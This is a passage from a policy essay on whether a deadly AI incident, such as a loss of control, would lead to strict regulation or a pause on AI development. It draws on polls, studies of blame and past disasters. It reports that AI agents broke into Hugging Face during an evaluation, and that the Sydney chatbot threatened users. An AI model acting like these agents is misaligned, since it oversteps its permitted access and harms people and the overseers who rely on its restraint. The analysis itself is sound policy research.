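The dates make the accord easier to judge than most voluntary promises, since outsiders will at least be able to ask whether each company hired an auditor on time. They will find it harder to tell whether the auditor is allowed to publish unfavorable findings, or what happens if a company ignores them. The accord may also have made legislation less likely by giving opponents of a law an alternative to cite, although the Senate talks had already stalled by the time Trump signed the accord.

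The Super Intelligence Force is an official inquiry with 120 days to report to the president. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the defence secretary is a member. These appointments would matter if the government later wanted direct control of AI companies. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force's charter requires it to consider whether the law should make AI companies tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Its report is also supposed to cover the consequences of excessive regulation. Trahan objected that the Force lacked a lasting strategy backed by congressional authority.

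Several US states passed binding laws requiring developers to publish safety plans or report critical incidents, and Illinois required safety audits. Crowell & Moring attribute these laws partly to concern about the break-ins, although some, such as California's SB 53, are older than the episode. So even in the United States, a warning without deaths led to more than talk, though not in Congress.

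The federal government did make one binding rule in November, but it was aimed at China. On 29 October The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials suspected a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive of working for China, a claim the Chinese foreign ministry called groundless. Eighteen days later the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, though officials may already have been preparing the rule. By contrast, more than four months after the break-in, no comparable federal rule applied to AI developers. The Commerce Department already had legal power over exports, and tighter controls on China suited both politicians who wanted to win an AI race and those who feared one.

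In September, Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. After they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent also called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

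These were still mostly verbal commitments. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that none of the written statements after the talks mentioned the military agreement. When asked what minimal safeguards would mean, Trump said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The incident channel could still be useful in a case much like July's. If an American company's agents strayed into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need a way to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack, though Beijing might not believe it.

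### What changes when people die

Congress acts faster when people already feel the effects of an emergency. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) contrasts Congress's hesitation over AI with its quick action on COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis, and quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." The break-in at Hugging Face was not such a moment for most Americans, so Congress's failure to pass a law afterward is weak evidence of how it would respond to an AI disaster that killed several thousand people.

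The two precedents don't fully support the hopeful forecast, though. In both, governments responded quickly largely by spending money, on vaccines and economic support in one case and on rescuing the financial system in the other. Restricting a rich industry is politically harder. After a deadly AI incident, legislators might find it easiest to quickly pass funding for victims, cyber defence or military AI, and rules for developers might follow much later or not at all.

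Deaths would remove only some of the obstacles of 2026. Leaders could recall members from a recess, and it would be hard for a Speaker to tell bereaved families that a special session was premature. Disputes between committees might also seem petty for a while. Johnson could still make his argument about China, and it would be much stronger if people blamed the deaths on Chinese hackers. Trump might also remain hostile to regulation. We can't tell from this case how far he would change his mind, because he never had to defend his position after a fatal AI incident.

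Legislators are better prepared for a disaster than they were in July 2026, which favours reform whatever the number of deaths. They now have bills drafted, including one that would let a minister halt a company's AI development in an emergency. In the US, more than two dozen House members from both parties belong to an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When AI systems fail, they plan to consult contacts in industry and the intelligence community about the cause and advise Congress on a response. Congress has therefore gained some practice from the 2026 intrusions, although it passed no federal law for developers in response.

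The 2026 intrusions could also make the next response worse. If more intrusions follow and none does visible harm, politicians may get used to them, and the next researcher who resigns with a warning may get less attention than Coxon did. The public doesn't seem to have got used to them yet. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", and WPXI quotes an advocate of compulsory audits who was more hopeful about federal rules than she had been a year before. If a deadly incident happened in 2027, Congress would have different leaders and several draft bills to choose from, but the president who would have to sign the result has called the danger a hoax.

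## How an incident comes to be blamed on AI

A deadly AI incident in 2027 would change policy only if people noticed it, found it surprising and held AI development responsible. A 2026 analysis separates whether a warning shot occurs from whether it succeeds, and lists eight conditions for success. The analysis, written by advocates of a halt to frontier AI development, considers it quite plausible that no warning shot will ever lead to an adequate response, so it advises against waiting for one.

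The event has to be likely enough to happen, and it has to happen while governments can still prevent something worse. It has to make a strong impression, and it has to be sudden because people get used to harm that builds up slowly. It also has to be unexpected, since people who fully predicted it would have no reason to change their minds. People then have to blame AI for it and turn against further development. Finally, a workable policy has to be ready, with well-placed advocates.

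The table omits that last condition because it depends on political preparation and hardly at all on the kind of disaster. The grades are rough. The analysis covers pandemics and cyberattacks but leaves fully autonomous rogue AI to later work, so the last column applies its conditions to a new case.

| Condition | AI-assisted pandemic | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Loss of control with deaths |
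|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen | Uncertain | Strong | Uncertain |
| Early enough for governments to act | Uncertain | Strong | Uncertain |
| Visceral | Strong | Strong if essential services stop | Strong |
| Sudden | Strong | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Unexpected | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| People believe AI caused it | Weak | Strong | Uncertain |
| People turn against AI development | Weak | Weak | Strong if they blame the developer |

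One weak grade doesn't necessarily stop an incident from shocking people. Most people expect cyberattacks, but they would still be shocked by one that left a country without power for a month.

### A pandemic that nobody can trace

Almost everyone would notice an engineered pandemic, but they might never learn that AI was involved. Nobody has settled where COVID-19 or even the 1918 influenza began. Showing that a chatbot helped would be harder still, because the virus might look no different from one that evolved naturally or that experts designed without AI.

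The best evidence of AI's role would probably be in a company's records. Suppose a terrorist used a chatbot running on its developer's servers. The developer may have kept his conversations only if its safeguards flagged them as dangerous, and safeguards that failed to stop him may also have failed to flag him. He could have divided his questions among several accounts and models so that no conversation looked alarming. Even if the developer found evidence, it might prefer to conceal it. A careful terrorist would avoid monitored chatbots and use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately.

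This route works only if he used a monitored model, the developer kept the records, someone connects them to the outbreak, the developer hands them over, and the public believes the result. If each step had a 70% chance (an invented figure) once the previous ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 17%.

Police could learn the truth in other ways, for example by arresting the terrorist and searching his computer. People can also blame AI without proof, just as many formed firm opinions about the origin of COVID-19. But suspicion is a poor basis for halting a large industry. Companies would say that nobody had shown their models were involved, and they might be right.

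Clear proof of AI's role in an outbreak might still not turn people against AI development, because many would also see AI as part of the solution. Governments would want to use it to develop drugs and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Spending on pandemic defences would be sensible whatever the cause, but it would do little to slow frontier AI.

### Why a cyberattack may lead to more AI

Cyberattacks get the public's attention when they disrupt daily life, even if they are technically simple. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States, reached only the company's billing systems, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution. Drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved.

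AI's role would be easier to establish in a cyberattack than in a pandemic. AI agents can leave signs such as code changes made faster than any person could type. In 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation in which its AI agent had done most of the work. Attackers now have such easy access to AI that investigators may come to assume it played some part, but they can't always confirm this quickly. After a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, AI's role remained unconfirmed.

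The same familiarity makes an attack less surprising. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, but only 33% saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Someone who already expects AI-assisted hacking could learn almost nothing about the risk of extinction from news of a bad attack.

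AI developers can also answer calls to stop by arguing that defenders need their models. After the 2025 operation, Anthropic argued that the abilities that make its model useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. This is partly true, because a capable model can find weaknesses for defenders to repair before anyone exploits them. But it is a better argument for giving defenders early access to new models than for releasing them to everyone. It would also become less convincing if attacks kept succeeding against companies that had bought the best AI defences.

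If a hostile state had carried out the attack, public anger at that state would make restraint less likely still.

### Deaths without a human culprit

A loss of control, in which an AI system kills people whom nobody meant to harm, is the kind of incident most likely to turn people against AI development, because there is no terrorist or foreign government to blame. But people would first have to recognize that a loss of control had happened. In the example of the intensive-care patients, the deaths would be reported one hospital at a time. The first hospital might blame a power failure and the second a faulty update. Lawyers would suggest explanations that protected their clients, and some families would suspect murder. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story.

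Experiments on much smaller harms suggest that people are reluctant to blame AI systems. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors divided fault for several harms involving generative AI. They assigned any fault to the AI system in only 97 of 389 valid responses, or 25%. The share was nearly 40% in cases about a leaked manuscript and deleted data, where the company that deployed the system had contributed to the harm. It was 16% in a case about a faked kidnapping and 10% in one about a weight-loss plan, where the company had not. One juror gave the system less fault for revealing confidential information "because it is up to the deployer to teach it that". In a second phase, the jurors moved some of the blame from the AI system to the victim or the user.

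Blame on the developer may matter more for AI policy, because if people blame only the machine, withdrawing it looks like a complete solution. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) found that people considered the developer a major cause of harm even though it was far removed from the final act. When the developer was included, people assigned a smaller causal role to the human user but not to the AI. People also judged a human to be more of a cause than an AI that did the same thing.

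How people describe an incident may affect whom they blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) studied how people assign blame when an AI system decides which medical patients get priority. Participants who explained their judgement without mentioning the developer or user blamed the system more, while those who mentioned them blamed the developer more. The participants chose their own explanations, so the difference could reflect what they already believed. Still, a headline about a "rogue AI" that leaves out the company's name may encourage readers to see the deaths it reports as a freak event.

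Americans also seem more worried about people using AI than about AI acting alone. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. The poll came after the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents clearly did something nobody had asked for. After a disaster with an unclear cause, many people would probably look for a human culprit first.

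### Near misses and habituation

Gwern's objection that a "warning shot" is a conclusion, not an observation, applies even when everyone agrees on the facts. His main example in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Sydney couldn't carry out its threats, so people found them funny and made songs and memes about them. Microsoft patched the chatbot, and similar personas in later models were no longer news.

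Gwern expects early attempts by AI systems to deceive people or gain power to look amateurish, like a small child coldly threatening to kill someone. Adults can laugh at the child because nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but nobody has a comparable reason to trust that an AI system will become decent as its capabilities grow.

People disagree about near misses in other fields too. Some think the Cold War's false alarms show how close the world came to nuclear war, while others think they show that the danger was exaggerated, because no city was destroyed. A plane crash or an explosion at a steel plant usually follows many smaller faults, which look like obvious warnings only after the accident. Workers had learned to ignore those faults because nothing bad followed, which safety researchers call the "normalization of deviance".

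Deaths are harder to explain away because nobody can claim that nothing bad happened, and bereaved families and lawsuits can keep attention on the cause for years. But people can still dispute whether AI was responsible, or whether a more capable system would be more dangerous. Gwern suspects that some people would dismiss even a tactical nuclear strike on Kyiv as part of an existing war. An AI company could similarly blame the hospital deaths on a defect in one medical product.

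People can also get used to real harm if it increases in small steps. Police drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused regional outrage but no lasting response. In April 2026, Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines, yet the press has mostly treated robot assaults as news about the defence industry. Many people once thought a computer passing as human in conversation would be momentous. When chatbots began to pass, experts argued over whether the test had been strict enough, and the public got used to talking to chatbots.

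A disaster that followed a long series of smaller AI incidents would therefore be less surprising than one with no such history. But people might also learn from the smaller incidents what a loss of control looks like, and so recognize the disaster sooner. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether anyone has explained the smaller incidents to them.

### How much incidents change opinion

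The best experimental evidence concerns deception in election campaigns, which is far less serious than mass death. In June 2024, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke randomly divided 1,985 Americans into four groups (*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, 2024). Three groups read about different uses of AI in campaigns, and a control group read nothing. Support for immediately stopping the development and use of powerful AI was 29% in the control group and 38% among those who read about deception.

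A second experiment, with 4,451 people, named the party responsible for the deception. Democrats became more likely to support a halt whichever party was named. Yet neither the parties' supporters nor independents thought any worse of the party that had used AI to deceive voters. Party loyalty could explain this among supporters, but not among independents. The mock jurors mostly blamed people, whereas these voters disapproved of what a party had done and wanted AI stopped.

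A nine-point rise is large for a short text about something that killed nobody. Jungherr and colleagues think real events could have a stronger effect, because people would see emotional images and repeated coverage and discuss the events with friends. But the experiment measured opinions only once, so we can't tell how long the rise lasted. No study seems to have followed the same people for months after they learned of an AI incident. This is a serious gap, since a legislature can take even longer to pass a law.

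The Hugging Face break-in gives some evidence of how people react to a real event. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, held in late July and again in August. The July script arguing for safety rules cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The August script replaced those warnings with an account of the break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed speculative in July now seemed plausible.

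Congress had reacted more to a researcher's resignation than to the break-in, but these groups suggest that ordinary voters may react differently. The evidence is thin, though. Engagious gives no sample size or percentages, and it changed other parts of the script between the rounds, so the break-in may not explain all of the change in responses. The participants also heard the story from someone trying to persuade them, whereas most Americans had to come across it in the news.

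National polls show little change over the same period. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good, according to surveys collected in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026). By late September, after the break-in and the warnings from inside the industry, a Quinnipiac University poll found 53% and 34%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That rise is within the poll's margin of error.

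Opinion of AI had started to worsen before the break-in. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten of the 3,270 adults surveyed by Gallup and Bentley University in May thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Anyone who compared opinion in 2025 with opinion in September 2026 could easily blame the intrusions for a change that had other causes.

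The polls also suggest that a disaster could add little to support for regulation, which is already high. In September, a Quinnipiac University poll found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. A disaster could have more effect on how much people care. Someone who favours safety standards but votes on fuel prices puts little pressure on Congress, but might put on more after an AI system killed a relative. A disaster could also increase support for stricter measures, since only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down.

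Some incidents are more likely than others to have that effect. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and asked them to choose between hypothetical sets of rules. People who thought AI was risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally more strongly preferred safety over innovation. Being on the political left or right made no difference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear energy, where dramatic events have strongly affected what people want from regulation.

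Their survey can't show that an incident would cause such a change, because people who already fear AI may differ from others in more than that fear. If an incident did cause one, the hospital deaths would probably change opinion more than an intrusion into a website for developers, because almost anyone can imagine being a patient.

### Who shapes the story

After a disaster, many of the people best placed to explain it would benefit from a particular explanation. The AI developer may hold the only detailed records of what its system did and decide how much of them outsiders can examine, as OpenAI did after the July break-in. It would have good reason to emphasize the criminal who misused its model, the hospital that installed it badly or the defences that better AI could provide. Any of these explanations could be true. Public Citizen, a campaign group that favours stricter rules, accuses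 the major companies of massive lobbying and of setting up "phony" coalitions to win over the public. Most Americans would probably doubt the companies' account of a disaster, since 74% said in a September Quinnipiac University poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

AI companies might disagree about what to blame. If a terrorist had used an open-weight model, companies that keep their models private could blame the practice of releasing models for anyone to download. Advocates of open models could reply that he might have found the same information in textbooks, or that a chatbot running on a private model might have helped him without anyone finding out. The dispute could lead to a ban on releasing certain models for download that wouldn't restrict the most capable private ones.

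Security agencies would have a large influence on what gets blamed for a cyberattack, because they may be the only ones able to identify the attacker. They can also keep their evidence secret, so it would be hard for others to check whether an AI agent had exceeded its instructions or a foreign government had ordered the attack. An agency whose job is to counter hostile states will naturally look for a hostile state behind the attack. If the failed system belonged to its own country's military, the agency would have a further reason to say little.

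Safety campaigners want people to see a disaster as a sign of worse to come. The script that worked in Engagious' August groups began with familiar complaints about jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the break-in, and only then introduced catastrophic risks and proposed laws. Campaigners could adapt it within hours of a disaster, long before investigators knew the cause. If they blamed AI on the first day and the cause turned out to be a power failure, people would have good reason to doubt them next time.

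## When disasters produce strict regulation or a pause

Campaigners with a convincing story about a disaster still need a law to propose and officials who can pass it. After some past disasters, campaigners had both, and governments quickly put strict limits on whole industries. That history is the best reason to think an AI disaster would lower existential risk.

### Why only some disasters change the law

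In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described three mostly independent "streams": the problems that officials recognize, the proposals that experts have worked out, and politics, which includes elections, interest groups and the public mood. A policy window opens when the three meet, according to *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026). A disaster can force officials to recognize a problem and can change the public mood, but someone still has to write a workable bill. If nobody has one ready, lawmakers may settle for whatever proposal is available.

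Other researchers have since split the policy window into two stages. In the first, a problem is matched with a proposal and legislators take up the issue. In the second, they decide what to do, and vetoes and the number of seats each party holds matter much more. In September 2026, Congress had taken up AI safety, but the issue stalled at the decision stage.

In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why only some of them change policy. He defines a "potential focusing event" as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals a danger of harm to a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention it will get. Signé reports that Birkland found the effect depends on whether the public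 already cares about the subject, whether the cause is clear, and whether organized groups are ready to act. In a later paper, *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process*, Birkland criticized his own early models for looking at the features of events and ignoring the state of politics and of the available proposals.

The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also get enormous attention but seldom lead to new laws, because rival groups flood the debate with their own explanations and remedies, according to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). *During Disaster* adds that a single event usually isn't enough, and that opportunities to change policy tend to arise as people gain experience of a problem. If so, the intrusions of 2026 may have made a later AI disaster more likely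 to change the law, even though they produced no federal law for developers themselves.

AI companies could supply a ready-made proposal for lawmakers to adopt after a disaster. Signé notes that some researchers call the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can draw attention to one problem over another, present their own products as the solution and pay for the lobbying. The resulting law could pass quickly but do little to restrain anyone.

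### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Thalidomide was a sedative that many women in Europe, Canada and elsewhere took for morning sickness. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The United States mostly escaped because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), found the evidence of safety too weak and refused to approve the drug. But the company hoping to sell it had already sent supplies to 1,200 American doctors, and about 20,000 patients took it. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* counts 17 American children born with deformities tied to thalidomide.

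Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, but he was mainly interested in high prices and misleading advertisements. When thalidomide became big news in 1962, he reintroduced his bill with provisions that the FDA had drafted. Both houses passed it unanimously in October, less than a year after the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide. Until then, a company could sell a new medicine if the FDA failed to act within 60 days. Under the new law, it had to wait for approval and show through controlled studies that the medicine worked.

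Requiring proof that a drug works had little to do with the danger of thalidomide, which would have been just as harmful if it had been an excellent sedative. Kelsey had also blocked its approval under the old law. So the disaster led Congress to pass a much broader law than it needed to prevent the same failure. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that a disaster involving a modest AI system could lead to rules for the most capable ones.

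The law also seems to have slowed the industry. An economist's study of the amendments, Peltzman (1973), found that the cost of compliance had markedly reduced drug innovation. It also found that patients lost far more from the good drugs they never got than they saved by avoiding useless ones, a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases. *Some Links* (2020), a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, gives Peltzman's estimate that approvals of new drugs fell by 60% in the decade after the amendments. Some of that fall may have had other causes. The FDA's defenders thought researchers were running out of easy discoveries, while critics replied that innovation had fallen less in other countries.

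Peltzman counted the lost innovation as a cost, but someone who thinks frontier AI could kill everyone might count a 60% fall in new frontier models as the main benefit. Fewer models would not necessarily be less dangerous, though. If approval became slow and expensive, AI developers might release fewer models and make each one more capable.

### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a stuck valve and mistakes by operators led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Nobody has shown that it killed anyone. The federal regulator stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, and then required changes to control rooms, operator training and emergency plans across the industry. It could act quickly, without waiting for Congress, because it already had the power to license reactors.

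The effect of the Three Mile Island accident on American nuclear power is hard to separate from the industry's existing troubles, although people often credit the accident with ending its growth. Orders for new reactors had peaked in 1973 and almost stopped by 1978, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. The number of working reactors kept rising after the accident, from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990, because utilities finished many of the plants they had started. The accident made those plants slower and more expensive to build, and it probably helped to deter new orders for decades. An AI disaster in the next few years would probably hit an industry in the middle of a boom, with far more money and political support than nuclear power had in 1979.

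### The gain-of-function pause

In October 2014, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Such experiments are a type of gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, often to learn how it might evolve in nature. Scientists had been arguing about the safety of this research for several years, and the pause came after a series of accidents at US government laboratories that summer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention feared that dozens of its staff had been exposed to live anthrax, and a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room near Washington. Nobody fell ill, and neither incident involved gain-of-function research.

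The pause stopped 21 projects, although the National Institutes of Health later made exceptions for 10 of them. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing risky proposals one at a time.

This is a surprisingly good precedent for advocates of an AI pause, because a few near misses led to a three-year halt in a field that had not caused them. But the government was funding the research and could halt it by withholding the money. It couldn't stop foreign or privately funded laboratories that way, and it has no similar leverage over AI companies, which mostly spend their investors' money. We also don't know whether the pause prevented an outbreak, and when it ended, scientists still disagreed about which experiments were worth the risk.

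### COVID-19

A higher death toll does not necessarily lead to stricter prevention. COVID-19 killed far more people than any of these accidents, and Congress responded quickly. An $8.3 billion emergency bill introduced on 4 March 2020 became law two days later. But DeLeo and colleagues examined the eleven COVID-19 laws that Congress passed between March and August, including a $2 trillion relief package, and found that none of them changed policies or institutions to prevent a similar crisis. The money went to things like testing, sick pay and loans to small businesses.

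Their study ends in 2020, when Congress was still dealing with the emergency, so it doesn't cover what legislators learned later. The later record is a little better. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, though the United States had already announced that it was leaving the organization. In the same month, President Trump ordered a new pause on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The pause came five years after the pandemic began, and a later president could cancel it.

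DeLeo and colleagues think COVID-19 was a poor focusing event in Birkland's sense. It wasn't sudden, since American officials had weeks of notice. It affected the whole world instead of one place, and health officials knew about it before most of the public did. People also never agreed on where it came from.

| Case | Cause | Remedy at hand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | One drug | A bill already before Congress | Lasting law within a year |
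| Three Mile Island | One plant | A regulator with power over licences | Lasting and costly rules |
| Laboratory accidents of 2014 | Careless handling in a few laboratories | Withholding federal grants | A three-year pause, then reviews |
| COVID-19 | Disputed | Money for relief, but no agreed plan for prevention | Huge relief, little prevention |

A clear cause and a remedy that officials could use at once seem to have mattered more than the number of deaths. Four cases can't prove this, and the first two are famous partly because so much followed from them, whereas many accidents lead only to an inquiry. Still, the pattern suggests that two AI disasters that killed the same number of people could have very different results. Patient deaths caused by one company's hospital system would resemble the thalidomide case, while a virus that someone may have designed with a chatbot would be more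 like COVID-19.

### Would governments curtail AI research?

The writer David Chapman made the COVID-19 comparison in a widely shared Twitter post. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (lc, 2022), a reply by a pseudonymous user of the LessWrong forum, argued that Three Mile Island was the better precedent. In lc's view, the public can blame an industry for a reactor accident, but only dull institutional failures for deaths in a natural pandemic. Companies such as Google and Facebook were already unpopular, so lc expected AI research to come close to a shutdown if the press could pin millions of deaths on one of their laboratories.

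The argument doesn't require governments to respond wisely. lc expects something like the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, with pointless security measures and a war in the wrong country, but also a large and lasting effort against the threat. AI companies might face regulation like the FDA's for drug companies or, after a worse disaster, like that for builders of nuclear plants.

Commenters pointed to other differences between the two precedents, several of which strengthen lc's case. The United States can prevent meltdowns at home whatever other countries do, but it can't keep out a pandemic alone. Restricting AI research resembles pandemic prevention in this respect, since a dangerous AI system built abroad could harm Americans too. Voters also notice public money spent on prevention more than they notice growth lost to regulation. Here, restricting AI research would resemble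 nuclear regulation, because it would cost the government little directly.

One commenter on the nuclear comparison argued that the real pressure had been against military uses of nuclear power, which nevertheless seemed to have escaped serious regulation. By analogy, a government might stop ordinary people from buying powerful chips but let the leading laboratories continue, perhaps under military contracts. Existential risk might then hardly fall, because the most capable systems would be exempt.

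Others doubted that anyone could enforce the restrictions. Uranium is rare and inspectors can detect it, whereas chips have thousands of innocent uses and anyone can copy code. A banned laboratory might also change its name or move abroad. lc replied that a laboratory would lose money and staff by moving, and that the FDA slows medical research far outside the United States, where it has no authority. This is plausible while a few rich companies in a few countries lead the field, but much less so if someone could build a dangerous system on an old laptop. Another commenter thought the whole dispute depended on whether that was possible. By 2026 the evidence favoured lc on this point, since training a frontier model still took enormous data centres, but this may not last.

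Rob Bensinger thought lc's title was too confident, and said that a disaster could plausibly either delay or hasten general AI. He was surer that it wouldn't turn a civilization that was failing badly at AI safety into one that handled it reasonably well. lc agreed with him about that, so they disagree less than it seems. lc predicts that governments would hold back AI research, and Bensinger doubts that this would be enough.

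Despite this optimism, lc considers such a disaster unlikely, because an AI system able to kill millions against its developers' wishes would probably be able to kill everyone. A commenter who expected strong rules after a large disaster worried that small disasters, which are more likely, would not produce them.

### How restraint would reduce existential risk

If lc is right and governments do restrict AI research, the most obvious benefit is more time for safety research. Researchers don't yet know how to make sure that an AI system much more capable than people would do what its developers intend, and a pause could let them work on the problem before anyone builds such a system. This only helps if the work continues during the pause and the extra time is long enough to matter.

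How much a pause helps depends on how much safety research gets done during it. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous AI is five years away and the necessary safety research is equally likely to take any length of time from 0 to 20 years. Without a pause, there is a 25% chance that the research finishes first. A two-year pause gives researchers seven years and raises the chance to 35%. But safety researchers often need to experiment on the most capable models. If the pause cuts them off from new models and halves their speed, they do only one year's worth of work in those two years, and the chance is 30%.

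| Scenario | Chance that safety research finishes first |
|---|---|
| No pause | 25% |
| Two-year pause, research at full speed | 35% |
| Two-year pause, research at half speed | 30% |
| The same, but developers then make up one lost year | 25% |
| The same, but developers then make up both lost years | 20% |

The last two rows allow for a rush when the pause ends. Chip factories would presumably keep running during a pause on training, and engineers would keep having ideas, so developers could resume with more computing power and better methods. In the last row, dangerous AI arrives on the original date, and the pause has done net harm because safety research went slowly for two years. Governments could reduce the rush by limiting the stock of chips as well as their use, or by lifting the restrictions in stages.

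More money and staff could speed up the research. If twice as many good researchers doubled its pace, they would do ten years of work in five, and the chance in the example would rise from 25% to 50% without a pause. But new people need training and may work on the wrong thing. One of lc's commenters expected Congress to award grants by criteria that made sense to Congress, much as it did after declaring a "war on cancer".

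The results also have to reach the developers who need them most. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, an EA Forum post about the probability of an AI catastrophe, argues that when safety measures are optional, careful companies adopt them and slow down while reckless ones pull ahead. That conclusion depends on safety measures putting the companies that adopt them at a disadvantage. A technique that made models both safer and more useful would spread without any law. But for measures that do create a disadvantage, the argument is a good reason to combine research money with binding rules, and a disaster is one of the few events that might lead to both at once.

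Strict regulation could take the form of licensing. The drug law of 1962 is an attractive model because it required companies to prove their case to the FDA before selling a drug. Previously, they could sell it unless the FDA objected in time. But approval before sale would come too late for some AI systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any customer could use them in that form. A licence would therefore also have to cover training and internal testing. The regulator would need a test that separates safe systems from dangerous ones, and AI has nothing as reliable as a controlled drug trial. Without such a test, officials could refuse every licence, which amounts to a pause, or approve systems on weak evidence.

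Limits on computing power avoid some of this difficulty because inspectors can count chips without understanding the model that runs on them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Countries would monitor large collections of advanced chips and be ready to restrict their use. They could then agree on a "Halt", a worldwide stop to frontier development and deployment, whenever they had the political will. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks human extinction is likely if AI development continues as it is now.

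In Kingdon's terms, the Off Switch is a proposal prepared for a policy window that hasn't opened. It matters especially after a disaster, because a government that wanted to halt AI development immediately would otherwise have to locate the chips first. The means of halting development don't yet exist. Barnett and Scher's agenda lists basic questions that nobody has answered well, such as which computers would need monitoring during a halt and how to check that their owners weren't secretly training a model.

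### How a pause could fail

A pause could fail if some developers ignored it. If one country stopped and another didn't, the second might take the lead and might be less careful. Secret projects would be a danger even under a worldwide agreement. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a critique of a proposed ban on superintelligence, warns that the eventual winner could be an underground laboratory. If the ban also covered publications that might advance AI, that laboratory might never learn about new safety research.

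The danger from groups that secretly violate a pause depends on how far behind the frontier they are. A hidden group with a few hundred chips poses little danger if a frontier model needs many thousands. But better methods reduce the number of chips a given capability requires, so a chip limit that worked in the first year might be far too loose in the tenth. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit until it affected universities and ordinary businesses, and support for the pause would probably weaken just as enforcement became more intrusive.

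Support for a pause would fade as people forgot the disaster. Barnett and Scher want a halt to last until researchers have justified confidence that they can proceed safely, which the two say might take decades. The gain-of-function pause lasted three years, and OpenAI's own pause in 2026 lasted 11 days. A law with a fixed end date would be easier to pass, but it would encourage companies to prepare for that date. If the law instead lasted until developers met a safety standard, companies would have no date to prepare for, but they would have a strong incentive to lobby for a lower standard.

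Even a successful halt would carry its own risk, because any authority able to find and shut down every large AI project in the world would be hard to resist if it abused that power. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of losing control of AI, misuse and war as low under their plan, but the risk of "bad lock-in", such as a permanent authoritarian regime, as medium.

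## Regulation that fixes the visible failure and leaves the larger risk

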